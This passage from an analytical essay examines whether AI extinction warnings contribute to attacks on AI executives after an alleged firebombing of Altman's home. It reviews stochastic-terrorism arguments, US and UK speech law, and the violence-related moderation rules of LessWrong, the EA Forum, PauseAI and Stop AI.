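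Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, adds that calling such attackers lone wolves isn't accurate, because they are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". On this view, an attacker doesn't need orders, because other people online supply the belief that a catastrophe is coming, the names of people to blame and an audience to impress. The suspect's alleged wish to lead by example fits this view fairly well.

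But belief in an apocalypse very rarely makes anyone violent. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost all of them peaceful. Most of them presumably expect an act of God, though, which violence could not prevent. A forecast that a few companies will kill everyone is more dangerous in this respect, because someone who believes it might try to stop those companies by attacking their offices or their leaders' homes.

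The comparison leaves out a larger difference, which is that the Islamic State's leaders told their followers to kill, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI tell theirs not to. If we compare only the apocalyptic belief, we can't tell how much of the Islamic State's violence came from that belief rather than from the orders.

Abrams also discusses Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed people in a bombing campaign that lasted nearly 20 years because he thought modern technology would end in disaster. He was in prison years before LessWrong existed, so the AI safety community can't have influenced him. Some people would probably attack technologists even if nobody had ever published a p(doom).

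Abrams cites no study that measures whether people become more willing to use violence after hearing that AI may kill them. Such a study would be worth having, but it might miss the few people who would carry out an attack. If warnings push one listener in ten million towards an attack, a survey of a few thousand people will almost certainly not include that listener. The average respondent could become slightly less willing to use violence even as the risk of an attack rises.

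### The argument over stochastic terrorism

People sometimes use the term "stochastic terrorism" when they blame a speaker for an attack the speaker never requested. Angove (2024), in *Stochastic terrorism*, describes it broadly as the idea that influential people may inspire unknown actors to attack a group or person by demonising them. "Stochastic" means random. On this theory, people can predict that someone will attack but not who.

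A little arithmetic makes the idea clearer. Suppose *N* people hear a message. Each of them has a chance *p* of attacking someone within a year after hearing it, and would have had a chance *p*₀ without it. Then:

expected extra attacks = *N* × (*p* − *p*₀)

If ten million people hear the message and it raises each person's chance of committing an attack from one in 20 million to one in ten million, the expected number of attacks goes from 0.5 to 1. The message doubles the expected violence even though all but a handful of listeners behave as they would have anyway. If an attack then happens, there is a 50% chance that it would have happened without the message. Similarly, doctors know that smoking causes many cancers but usually can't prove that it caused a particular patient's.

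Researchers studying smoking could compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers. For warnings about AI, there is one serious candidate case, the attack on Altman's home. If one such attack happens in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be from one every 40 years to more than five a year (the 95% range for a count of one, if attacks occur independently). So we can't tell whether *p* is higher than *p*₀, which is the part of the claim that matters. Showing that *N* is large proves very little, because any widely heard message will have a few violent people in its audience.

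Critics say this makes the charge of stochastic terrorism easy to abuse. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous writer who calls it an unfalsifiable term for tying opponents to unrelated attacks. The writer's examples come from both sides of American politics. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, accused Republicans of it for criticising her, and people on the right made the same accusation about protests against immigration enforcement. After a gunman shot the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in 2011, many people blamed Sarah Palin, whose political committee had published a map with crosshairs over Giffords's district, although nobody has shown that the gunman had seen it.

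Researchers could test whether a message raised the rate of attacks if they had enough attacks to study and some way to compare people who had heard the message with people who hadn't, so "unfalsifiable" is a little too strong. But the accusation usually comes within days of a single attack, when nobody can test it.

Someone asked the same writer about Henry II of England, who is said to have wondered aloud who would rid him of a troublesome priest. Four of his knights then murdered the Archbishop of Canterbury. The writer called Henry's remark plain incitement. A king who drops a hint in front of armed men who serve him can expect one of them to act on it, and they can reasonably believe he wants them to. Yudkowsky has no such power over his readers, and he has repeatedly told them not to attack anyone.

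The theory would also forbid a great deal of truthful speech. Suppose a reporter discovers that a company has hidden evidence that its medicine kills people. Publishing the story might provoke somebody to attack the company's boss, and the more deaths the reporter has found, the more likely an attack becomes. If a small chance of violence were enough to make publishing wrong, people would have to stay quietest about the worst dangers. After the firebombing, one commentator wrote that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such attacks and had to stop. Mowshowitz notes that this argument leaves out whether the idea is true.

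One of his readers objected that drunk drivers go to prison for killing people even though they didn't mean to, because the deaths were foreseeable. The comparison is useful, but a correct warning can save lives, which drunk driving doesn't. Also, a drunk driver kills someone directly, while an attacker who hears a warning chooses to attack. The reader is still right that speakers should think about foreseeable harm. For instance, it would be sensible to check the facts more carefully than usual before accusing an identifiable person of something that a listener might think deserves death.

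### Forecasts and accusations

Mowshowitz defends blunt forecasts but wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers evil or "murderers". He also objects to saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He thinks people who believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect, whereas calling anyone who tries to build it a mass murderer assigns moral blame.

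This distinction fits Angove's description of stochastic terrorism, in which the speaker demonises somebody. Stating a probability of extinction does not do that by itself. Campaigners can argue for a pause or a treaty without persuading the public that Altman is wicked, so they would give up very little by dropping such language. Nobody has measured whether dropping it would make an attack less likely.

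The separation isn't complete, though, because a listener who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone, and knows that OpenAI is trying to build it, can work out whom to blame without being told. This is why Ball's criticism covers more than personal abuse. Even a polite forecaster may slightly raise the risk of violence, and has to weigh that against the danger of saying nothing.

Off-the-cuff remarks can cause trouble too. In a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader recalled an old podcast interview in which Yudkowsky imagined a treaty that involved the use of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said that he had forgotten the remark and had been trying to picture a surviving world rather than propose a policy. He withdrew the remark and apologised. That is the right response, but people who heard the podcast may never see the apology.

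Company executives have used frightening language as well. Abrams quotes Altman telling a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". She also mentions the investor Peter Thiel's lectures warning about a luddite antichrist. These men reach far more people than PauseAI does. A nervous listener may also find the danger more believable when he hears about it from the people building the technology. If talk of extinction causes violence, the executives share the responsibility, and Ball's complaint about the pause and stop campaigners leaves them out.

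Executives who warn of extinction mostly don't say that somebody must stop them, so their warnings may be less likely than campaigners' to direct anger at a particular person. But an executive who says his product might end civilisation and then keeps building it could make a listener angrier than any campaigner would.

Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks, but wants them to rely on "facts and not fear". This is good advice for people who exaggerate, but less helpful to those who find the facts themselves frightening. She cites as a model a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for sober, fact-based discussion, yet he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. He and Abrams could presumably agree that he should state this estimate calmly.

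### What a stated motive can show

If prosecutors prove that Moreno-Gama wrote the document and threw the firebomb, we will have good evidence that fear of extinction was his reason, as he understood it. We still won't know whether he would have attacked somebody without that fear, because people who are heading towards violence for other reasons often adopt a cause.

The target already suggests most of what the document adds. Imagine somebody who starts out evenly divided on whether the warnings made the difference. If they did, the attacker would very probably write about extinction, say with 95% probability. But somebody who was becoming violent because of an illness, and who for whatever reason chose an AI executive as his target, might well write about extinction too, say with 60% probability. By Bayes' rule the document should raise the chance that the warnings made the difference from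 50% to:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 61%

The 60% is a guess, and it is too high if an ill attacker would more often write about jobs or rich people. Lowering it to 20% raises the answer to 83%.

The order of events is more informative. PauseAI says that he joined its forum about two years before the attack, and his lawyer says that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, about two months before it. His parents say that his mental health problems were recent and that he had never harmed anyone. So he seems to have been interested in AI risk for well over a year without hurting anybody, which suggests that the illness was a more immediate cause than the belief. But much of this comes from people who want to help him, and prosecutors dispute it. Constant fear of extinction could also have contributed to his illness.

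Weiss-Blatt's claim that the rhetoric radicalised the suspect goes further than the public evidence. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric affected him and how much he joined because of what he already thought. The podcast leaves the same uncertainty, because he described his belief there but may not have explained how he came to hold it.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay guessed at what an attacker might have hoped to achieve. One thought he might have wanted to gain time by removing somebody who was driving the race. Another suggested he wanted to deter people who seek money and prestige from taking the job, by making them fear for their homes. A third pointed to the line about leading by example, in which the attacker seems mostly to want to prove that he meant what he said. That is uncomfortably close to the taunt that people who believe the forecasts but stay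 peaceful must be insincere. There is no sign that he had read any such taunts, but people who dare others to prove their sincerity with violence may be more dangerous than people who publish forecasts.

### Other explanations for violence against technology companies

Political violence in the United States had been growing more prominent for several years before the attack, and its targets included both Republicans and Democrats. Mowshowitz says this trend needs an explanation unrelated to AI. The response he found most frightening was in the comments on an Instagram post, where people with no apparent interest in extinction cheered the attack on. AFP also found TikTok commentators comparing the attackers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

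Lubrano connects the attacks of April 2026 to the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025, which he says was a response to Musk's work with the Trump administration. The vandals' complaint was about politics rather than superintelligence. If anger at rich technology executives is the common cause, warnings about extinction might mostly affect whom attackers choose and how they explain themselves, rather than how many attacks occur. The warnings could still put people such as Altman at greater risk.

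The Indianapolis shooting fits another explanation, that people become violent over something being built near their homes. Fear of losing a job could also lead somebody to attack an AI company, although none of these cases clearly involved that fear. AFP found no demonstrable ties between the attacks on supporters of AI, and the attackers didn't claim to belong to a common organisation.

Critics of AI companies have also faced threats. The scientist Gary Marcus said that an investor had called for violence against him.

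Mowshowitz predicts that over the next several years, most concern about violence linked to AI will have nothing to do with existential risk. This prediction is useful because it can be tested. Critics of the warnings, such as Weiss-Blatt, will have a much stronger case if most future attackers write about extinction and have spent years in AI safety forums. If attackers write about data centres, lost jobs or billionaires instead, that case will be weaker, even if the number of attacks rises.

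Researchers will need to count attacks rather than measure alarm. Rory Moran, who oversees executive protection at United Security, told AFP that he had seen "a clear uptick" in demand in recent months. Companies may hire more guards because the danger has risen or because one attack was widely reported, and a firm that sells protection has a reason to publicise rising demand.

### Whether organised groups restrain people

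PauseAI condemned the firebombing. In its statement it also called itself "that peaceful path" and said the world needs a thriving pause movement precisely to avoid such extreme situations. The idea is that frightened people are less likely to turn violent if they have something lawful to do, such as marching, writing to politicians and talking to others who share their fears. Mowshowitz thought it was inflammatory to say this just after an attack. He believes PauseAI sincerely opposes violence, but a hostile reader could take the statement as a warning of more attacks if people don't support the group.

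A movement spreads the forecast to more people, but it may also make each of them less likely to attack anyone (in the notation above, it raises *N* and might lower *p*). Nobody knows whether the net effect is more attacks or fewer. If a movement doubled the number of believers and cut each one's chance of violence by 60%, believers would commit 20% fewer attacks, but they would commit 20% more if it cut that chance by only 40%.

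The suspect's contacts with the two groups can support either side. By Sizemore's account, Stop AI's moderators responsibly refused to let him discuss violence. He then left, and nobody in the group could notice what he did next. A movement can only restrain people who want to stay in it. The rule may still have worked on others who asked a similar question, accepted the answer and stayed, but we wouldn't hear about them because such people never appear in the news.

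Lubrano's point about digital ecosystems also applies here. A person who talks to others online can absorb dangerous ideas from them, but they can also notice that something is wrong. A moderator may see an ambiguous message, or a friend may persuade the person to see a doctor. A man who has learned about AI from podcasts and executives' speeches and talks to nobody about it is less likely to meet anyone who will tell him to stop.

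If PauseAI and Stop AI closed, people would still find the forecasts in Yudkowsky's book and hear company heads describe their own products as an existential risk. The most responsible campaigners would probably go quiet first, because they worry most about causing harm, and frightened newcomers would then be left with the least careful people.

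## Where the law draws the line

An American court could almost never punish someone for giving a warning about AI, even if the warning slightly raised the risk of an attack on AI developers. The First Amendment protects all speech outside a few narrow categories, whereas British law punishes much more speech. The American categories that matter most here are incitement and true threats.

### Incitement

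Modern US law on incitement comes from a case about a Ku Klux Klan rally. A Klan leader invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a farm, where 12 hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. The leader said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

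In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction for advocating violence. Under its test, a state can punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. The Court distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is morally necessary, which is protected, from "preparing a group for violent action", which isn't. An essay arguing that it would be right to kill AI researchers, however repugnant, would therefore probably be lawful in the United States.

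Courts read the word "imminent" strictly. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an antiwar protester who had yelled that the crowd would take the street "later". The theory of stochastic terrorism holds that some unknown listener will attack at some unknown time, which is almost the opposite of what the legal test for incitement requires.

A civil rights boycott shows how much heated speech the rule protects. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to win equal treatment. Watchers outside the shops noted who broke the boycott, and organisers read the names aloud in church and printed them in a newspaper. Someone fired shots at boycott breakers' homes. Charles Evers, who led the boycott for the civil rights organisation NAACP, told a crowd in 1969 that if they were caught in the "racist stores", "we're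 gonna break your damn neck". A Mississippi court ordered Evers, the NAACP and more than a hundred others to pay the merchants about $1.25 million.

In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. It accepted that listeners might have taken Evers to be inviting violence, or at least trying to frighten them, but it saw his speeches as mostly a passionate plea for unity. Nearly all the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after his speech that year, and the trial judge found none after the 1969 speeches. The Court said that if violence had followed, there would have been "a substantial question" about his liability.

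The Court named three ways in which Evers could have been liable for what other people did:

- He authorised, directed or ratified a particular unlawful act.
- His speeches were likely to incite lawless action, and it followed within a reasonable time.
- His speeches, together with other evidence, showed that he had given specific instructions for violence.

Publishing a p(doom) does none of these things. The judgment also protects groups such as PauseAI. The man accused of firebombing Altman's home had joined its forum. A member of a group isn't liable for other members' violence unless the group had unlawful aims and the member specifically intended to further them. An organisation is liable for a member's violence only if it authorised or ratified that violence. The Mississippi judge had held the NAACP responsible partly because it never repudiated Evers, but the Supreme Court rejected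 that reasoning. PauseAI had good reasons to condemn the firebombing, but it wouldn't have been liable if it had stayed silent.

### Threats and repeated messages

A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, as opposed to a joke or exaggeration. In 1966 an 18-year-old told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. His audience laughed, and the Supreme Court later treated the remark as a crude way of opposing the president rather than a true threat.

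Unlike incitement, a threat can be unlawful even when violence isn't imminent, because the fear it causes is already a harm. The U.S. Supreme Court described that harm in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a musician he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and one read "You're not being good for human relations. Die." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances.

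Colorado convicted Billy Counterman of stalking after showing only that a reasonable person would have found his messages threatening. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment in 2023, holding that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. They don't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone.

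The Court sets a lower bar for punishing threats than for punishing incitement because speech that falls just short of incitement is often protest against the government, which American courts once let the state punish and now protect with special care. Statements that are almost threats are less often political, so deterring a few people from making them does less damage.

Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the Court had decided more than it needed to. Colorado had charged Counterman under a stalking law, which forbids repeated communications that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and do cause it. She agreed that recklessness was enough in such a case. For a single statement, she would have required proof that the speaker wanted to threaten somebody or was practically certain that people would take it as a threat. Her distinction matters for harassment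 of AI researchers because someone can frighten a person through persistence without making an explicit threat.

### Names, addresses and homes

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, considered the publication of targets' addresses in *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002). Between March 1993 and July 1994, gunmen killed three American doctors who performed abortions or ran an abortion clinic. Before each murder, activists had circulated a "wanted" or "unwanted" poster about the victim. In 1995 the American Coalition of Life Activists, a group that had split from other anti-abortion campaigners because it wouldn't condemn violence, released its own posters, declaring doctors "GUILTY" of crimes against humanity and giving some of their home addresses. The FBI advised the doctors to wear bulletproof vests.

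The majority found that the posters were a true threat, even though their text threatened no one, because after three murders a poster in that style had come to mean death, and the activists knew it. The same court cited a man who parked two Ryder rental trucks in the driveways of an abortion clinic. This was a threat, though he wrote nothing, because a Ryder truck had carried the Oklahoma City bomb. By this reasoning, a photograph of a burning bottle sent to an AI executive would mean something different after April 2026 than before.

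The activists' material also appeared on a website called the Nuremberg Files, which listed about 200 abortion providers and 200 other people whom its makers hoped to see on trial one day. The court thought this was offensive and provocative but protected. However, the site also greyed out the names of wounded doctors and struck through the names of dead ones, which helped turn the entries for the doctors who sued into a threat. An AI campaigner could presumably keep a list of engineers who ought to face a future tribunal, but would run a much greater legal risk by crossing out the name of anyone who was attacked.

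The vote was six to five, according to Women's eNews' *Anti-Abortion Leader Loses Two Court Fights* (2002). In dissent, Judge Alex Kozinski pointed out that Evers had openly talked of breaking necks and had said "we", while these activists never called for violence. There was no evidence that anybody had attacked a doctor after his name appeared on their posters, or that the activists or their associates would. He wrote that, at most, the posters encouraged strangers to act, which *Brandenburg* protects. He added that the result might be different if the activists had obtained private information unlawfully.

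Kozinski has the stronger argument if we compare only the words. The majority's case would be much weaker without the murders. The jury awarded the doctors and clinics $108.5 million in punitive damages alone, though the appeals court sent that part of the award back for review. The decision came before *Counterman* and judged threats by what a reasonable speaker would foresee. That standard may not have changed the outcome, because the law protecting clinics already required an intent to intimidate. An AI executive couldn't use that law and would have to rely on more general ones.

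Local governments can also restrict protests outside people's homes. After campaigners picketed the house of a doctor who performed abortions, the town of Brookfield, Wisconsin, banned residential picketing. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, but read it as covering only pickets aimed at one particular home. People can't easily escape a protest at their own front door the way they can look away from one in the street. A city with a similar law could use it to stop a vigil outside Altman's gate, but not a march through his neighbourhood or a protest at OpenAI's offices.

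### How British law differs

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the *Brandenburg* test. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. The publisher must intend the statement to encourage them or be reckless about whether it will. The offence does not require anyone to act on the statement or an attack to be imminent.

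In UK law, indirectly encouraging terrorism includes glorifying it, if people could reasonably infer that they should imitate it. The law defines terrorism broadly, to cover serious violence or serious damage to property for a political or ideological cause, when the aim is to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public. If the attack uses firearms or explosives, prosecutors don't have to prove that aim. A post praising the firebombing of an AI executive's house as an example for others could therefore be a crime in the UK but protected speech in the US.

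Harassment law differs too. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment, which includes alarming or distressing someone. When the target is one person, the conduct must happen at least twice. The harasser need not have known that his conduct amounted to harassment, as long as a reasonable person with the same information would have thought it did. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar standard for threats. The Act provides a defence for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, and courts must also respect the right to free expression, so persistent criticism of a company's boss isn't harassment merely because it upsets him.

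### Five statements compared

The table applies these tests to five posts that someone worried about AI might write. The answers are estimates, since courts look closely at context and nobody has brought these exact cases.

| Statement | Incitement (US) | True threat (US) | Encouraging terrorism (UK) | Harassment (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone." | No | No | No | Only if somebody keeps sending it to one person |
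| "States should enforce an AI treaty, by airstrike if necessary." | No | No | Very unlikely | No |
| "This executive is a murderer." | No | No, without more | Unlikely, without more | Possible if repeated |
| The executive's home address, with "someone should do something about him" | Probably not | Uncertain | Quite possible | Possible if repeated |
| "Join us tomorrow to burn down his house." | Probably | Probably | Probably | Possible if repeated |

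The forecast advocates nothing, so it can't be incitement. It isn't a threat either, even though it tells listeners that they will probably die. The Ninth Circuit gives the examples of a docter who tells a patient that she has six months to live, and a passer-by who shouts at somebody to get out of the way of a bus. Both warn of harm without expressing an intention to cause it. However, someone who sent the same forecast to one researcher every night for a year could be accused of stalking. The evidence in Counterman's stalking prosecution included messages as mild as "Good morning sweetheart".

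Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal does advocate force, but by governments under a treaty that doesn't exist yet, so no violence is imminent. He also couldn't carry out the strikes himself, so he isn't threatening anyone. *Brandenburg* protects even people who advocate illegal violence in general terms, and he is advocating a change in the law. British prosecutors would also struggle to make a case, because he is only encouraging members of the public to support the treaty.

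Calling an executive a murderer could be defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A public figure in the United States can win a defamation case only by showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Neal Horsley, who ran the Nuremberg Files website, sued over a similar remark. Women's eNews reports that a television host had called him effectively an "accomplice" in the murder of abortion providers, and that an appeals court in Atlanta ruled this wasn't libel. A campaigner who says that an executive's work will kill everyone, and calls him a murderer for it, is likewise condemning his conduct rather than reporting a killing. Saying that he poisoned a particular employee last March would be a claim of fact, and much riskier.

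The post with the address is the most difficult of the five. It sets no time, so it probably isn't incitement. Whether it is a threat depends on whether readers would take it to mean that the speaker, or people acting with him, will hurt the executive. The Ninth Circuit was persuaded by a history of posters followed by murders, and there is no such history with AI executives. The post would look worse if its author had praised the firebombing or added a picture of flames. Recklessness wouldn't be hard to prove soon after a widely reported attack, but prosecutors would first have to show that the post was a threat. Prosecutors in Britain would have an easier task, because they could argue that a reasonable reader would see the post as indirect encouragement to violence. The author's best defence would be that "do something" meant writing the executive a letter.

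The invitation comes closest to meeting every part of the US test. Its author plainly intends a crime and has named the day. A defence lawyer might argue that tomorrow isn't imminent, or that nobody would have come. The second argument would be stronger for an invitation from an anonymous account with no followers than for one sent to a dozen people who have already bought petrol. But if anyone agreed to join, prosecutors could charge conspiracy instead, and the First Amendment doesn't protect agreements to commit crimes.

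### Why lawful speech may still be wrong

American courts protect some speech that they consider worthless or harmful. The U.S. Supreme Court admits that its recklessness rule will let some people who make real threats go free, because prosecutors won't be able to prove what they were thinking. The Court accepts this because fear of prison may keep other people from saying things they have every right to say. So the fact that a court would protect a statement often shows only that letting the state punish it would be too dangerous.

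The First Amendment restricts the state, so it doesn't stop a forum or campaign group from setting stricter rules than the law does. Wrongly deleting a post also does far less damage than wrongly convicting its author. If Stop AI refused to let the suspect in the Altman case discuss violence on its server, as its co-founder says, it was right, even though *Brandenburg* would probably have protected much of that discussion. LessWrong takes the US threshold as a guide for its own rules, but a forum that followed that threshold exactly would have to allow a reasoned case for murder.

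The law also leaves out much of what makes speech about AI good or bad. It is legal to exaggerate a forecast to get attention. It is also legal for 500 strangers to each send a researcher one furious message. If they acted independently, none of them has engaged in a course of conduct under the British Act, even though the researcher receives 500 messages. A community can ask its members to stop once a few people have made the point.

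The law also differs between countries. If an American and a Londoner post the same sentence in the same thread, it may be a crime only for the Londoner, even though both posts are equally likely to encourage an attack.

Communities can still learn from the courts' reasons for caution. A forum that banned "dangerous rhetoric" without defining it would discourage people from discussing Yudkowsky's treaty as well as from posting addresses, because members couldn't tell which the ban covered. Moderators could avoid most of this problem by naming what they forbid, such as publishing anyone's home address.

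## The rules the community sets for itself

In 2012 Yudkowsky proposed rules for what people could say about violence on LessWrong. The rules would let moderators delete any post that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups, but thought experiments about strangers on trolley tracks could stay. Moderators could also delete posts about breaking laws that the police actually enforce against middle-class people, such as the law against kidnapping.

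He argued that talking about such violence makes it more likely and makes LessWrong look bad, and that many other message boards had banned similar talk without coming to any harm. He also argued that nobody gains from discussing a crime in public, because doing so spreads the idea if it is a bad one, and would be foolish on the internet even if the idea were somehow good.

When a reader asked whether the rule would cover forcing an AI researcher to keep his work from the military, Yudkowsky said yes. He complained that people kept claiming his institute's ideas implied violence against AI researchers, although nobody there had ever suggested it. He wanted a rule he could point to. People made much the same claim in taunts after the attack on Altman's home.

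Many readers thought Yudkowsky's rule was too broad, because people who argue for a war, a coup or a revolution are advocating violence against real people. One reader asked what the rule would have covered 250, 100 and 50 years earlier. Someone answered that an abolitionist would have been foolish to stand in the town square and shout his plans to free slaves, so banning that would have done no harm. But another reader pointed out that it wouldn't have been foolish to argue that people may free slaves by force. The rule could have covered that argument as well as the plans.

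His claim that nobody gains also overlooks people who aren't sure whether a crime would be justified and may learn from the replies that it wouldn't be. The person who wrote the post that prompted the proposal had withdrawn that post after a discussion, before any rule existed.

Other readers disliked how much his reasons had to do with reputation, and doubted that deletion would help even with that. One asked people to imagine that a blogger whose remarks had seemed faintly antisemitic received a comment calling for the murder of all Jews. People would have more reason to believe the blogger disagreed if he left the comment up and explained why it was wrong than if he quietly deleted it, since nobody would then learn what he thought.

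### Whether to delete violent posts

By 2026 LessWrong was more permissive than Yudkowsky had proposed. After a user objected that a call for violence had stayed up, Oliver Habryka, who heads the site's moderation, explained that general arguments for violence against some large group can stay because other members can answer them and vote them down. Members can also discuss whether the time has come for a revolution. Habryka said he would probably delete attempts to coordinate an attack. If someone announced plans to firebomb a company's office the next day and invited readers to join, Habryka would very likely remove the comment and tell the police what he knew about its author.

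Habryka hadn't decided exactly where the limits were and expected to judge cases one at a time. In the case that started the argument, moderators left the user's heavily downvoted comment up but stopped him from sending private messages. The user's profile also said he was looking for "cofounders" for some kind of cybercrime. Habryka thought the moderators would probably ask him to edit the profile, which is a mild response to an open invitation to commit crimes. Habryka also didn't settle how to handle a call to kill a named person that contains no plan or invitation.

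His approach depends partly on the members' views. He would be most likely to delete plans for violence that the community strongly opposes, and would let volunteers organise to help in the war in Ukraine. That seems reasonable for a war, but if a forum's members came to favour an unlawful attack, the forum would need a rule that didn't depend on their approval.

Habryka wants anyone who is thinking of doing something crazy to post about it and hear the counterarguments. If such posts were banned, these people could tell themselves that everyone secretly agrees but can't say so. Another participant worried that LessWrong's readers would wrongly suspect one another of sympathising with violence, but not that anyone would persuade them to attack someone. This participant compared deleting a violent post to destroying police body-camera footage, since both hide evidence. But a website can hide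 a post from the public and keep a copy for the police, so the need for evidence isn't a reason to leave the post up.

The user who had objected, and who disclosed earlier conflicts with Habryka, didn't expect violent posts to convert many readers either. He feared that people already willing to attack someone would find each other on LessWrong, because it is the obvious place to look for others who worry about AI. Some possible targets have good security, so a group might succeed where one person would fail.

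He also doubted that an absence of violent posts shows much about what members think. Suppose 20 members of the forum secretly favour violence. Saying so could ruin their reputations or bring the police to their door, so each has only a 1% chance of posting about it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is:

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

If a reader first thought it equally likely that the forum had 20 such members or none, a silent year should raise their probability of "none" only from 50% to 55%.

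Votes are better evidence than silence because voting is less conspicuous than posting. LessWrong shows a comment's total score and the number of people who voted. If every vote counted for one point, a comment with 40 votes and a score of −36 would have 38 votes against it and two in favour. Some sympathisers may also be afraid to vote, so the objector suggested an anonymous survey of established members.

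He also noticed a problem with relying on debate. LessWrong automatically limits how often unpopular users can post, so someone who argues for violence may get one comment and then be unable to answer the replies, which makes him less likely to change his mind. The objector suggested separate threads without this limit, hidden from most readers, where moderators would check every post for contact details.

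Disapproval shown on the site is also visible only to people who see the comment there. The objector had posted a screenshot of the comment on Twitter, and other members complained that he had left out its score. He replied that he had described the comment as "highly downvoted". Habryka has thought about making unpopular comments harder to screenshot without their scores, but hasn't found a design he likes.

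If LessWrong invites people to share violent thoughts and hear the counterarguments, it should also warn them that it may report them to the police. The objector's friend had reported the comment's author to the FBI. The objector approved, but thought a site that reports people should be open about it. Some people will say less after such a warning, although others will still announce their plans.

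After Habryka explained his position, the objector apologised for having misunderstood it. Both would remove practical plans for violence and allow arguments about when violence is justified. If someone posted a specific call to attack a person, moderators could replace the text with a short note that a call to violence had been removed, and keep any replies that didn't repeat the details. Readers would still see other members reject the call, and people looking for an accomplice would have nobody to contact.

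### A question about murder on the EA Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum is stricter. According to its *Guide to norms on the Forum*, moderators discourage, and may delete, material "advocating major harm or illegal activities", as well as material that readers could easily take as advocating either.

The moderators applied this rule to a post about eating meat, banning its author for a month for asking whether murdering a meat eater should be considered "ethical". Two established users, Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda, appealed. Three members of the moderation team who hadn't made the original decision reviewed the ban, according to an unusually detailed notice from the EA Forum.

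All three panel members thought the forum should have such a rule, but they disagreed about whether the post broke it. One thought the post was acceptable because it didn't call on anyone to act. The other two thought that phrasing it as a philosophical question made no difference, but they disagreed about whether it deserved a ban or only a warning. The author also had a record of posts that readers disliked and appeared to have lied about a second account. The panel replaced the ban with a warning and limited the author to one post a week and one comment every three days for three weeks.

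A critic thought even this went too far. Philosophers often ask whom it would be right to kill to save somebody else, and effective altruism grew partly out of such uncomfortable questions. The critic asked whether the moderators would also ban someone for quoting the philosopher Peter Singer on the value of a newborn's life. The critic argued that if a forum deletes whatever might look bad or inspire a disturbed reader, the most hostile and the craziest people end up deciding what everyone else can discuss.

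One defender of the ban preferred a simple rule against hypotheticals about murdering recognisable people, because moderators can't fairly decide which groups are suitable examples. Philosophers could often make the same point without violence, for instance by asking whether to leave someone to drown. Someone else then asked about the death penalty, which the forum had reason to discuss. The original poster could have asked whether the state should execute meat eaters and left everything else unchanged.

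That reply shows the rule is less simple than it looks, but it may still be worth having. Few useful discussions about AI need a named executive as the imaginary victim. A forum that banned such examples would lose very little, as long as people could still ask whether violence is ever justified and explain why they think it isn't.

Moderators also have to describe offences accurately. The EA Forum banned a different user for a month for "promoting violence", in a notice posted by brook. Another user read the public comments and found that the person had described an urge to use violence in a hypothetical situation, without advocating it. That may still deserve a ban, but "promoting violence" is a serious accusation to attach to someone's name.

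The table estimates how LessWrong and the EA Forum would treat four posts about AI.

| Post | Yudkowsky's 2012 proposal | LessWrong in 2026 | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Violence against AI companies could be justified." | Moderators may delete it | Probably stays | Probably removed |
| "Would it be ethical to kill this executive?" | Moderators may delete it | Unsettled | Probably removed |
| "States should enforce an AI treaty, by airstrike if necessary." | Unclear | Stays | Probably stays |
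| "Who wants to join me at their office tomorrow with petrol?" | Moderators may delete it | Removed, and probably reported to the police | Removed |

### What PauseAI and Stop AI ask of their members

Campaign groups need rules for protests as well as for online activity. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, everyone who joins a protest pledges to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and make no derogatory remarks. Protesters also pledge to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. They promise "action over doom", which means talking about what people can do about AI.

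PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids stalking, deliberate intimidation and threats at the group's events and in its online spaces, and it counts sharing someone's private information as a form of threat. Organisers can respond with anything from a quiet word to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. They can also suspend someone while they look into a complaint, and the suspension doesn't imply guilt. PauseAI wants complaints about its leaders to go to an outsider, but the published code lists that person's name as "to be confirmed".

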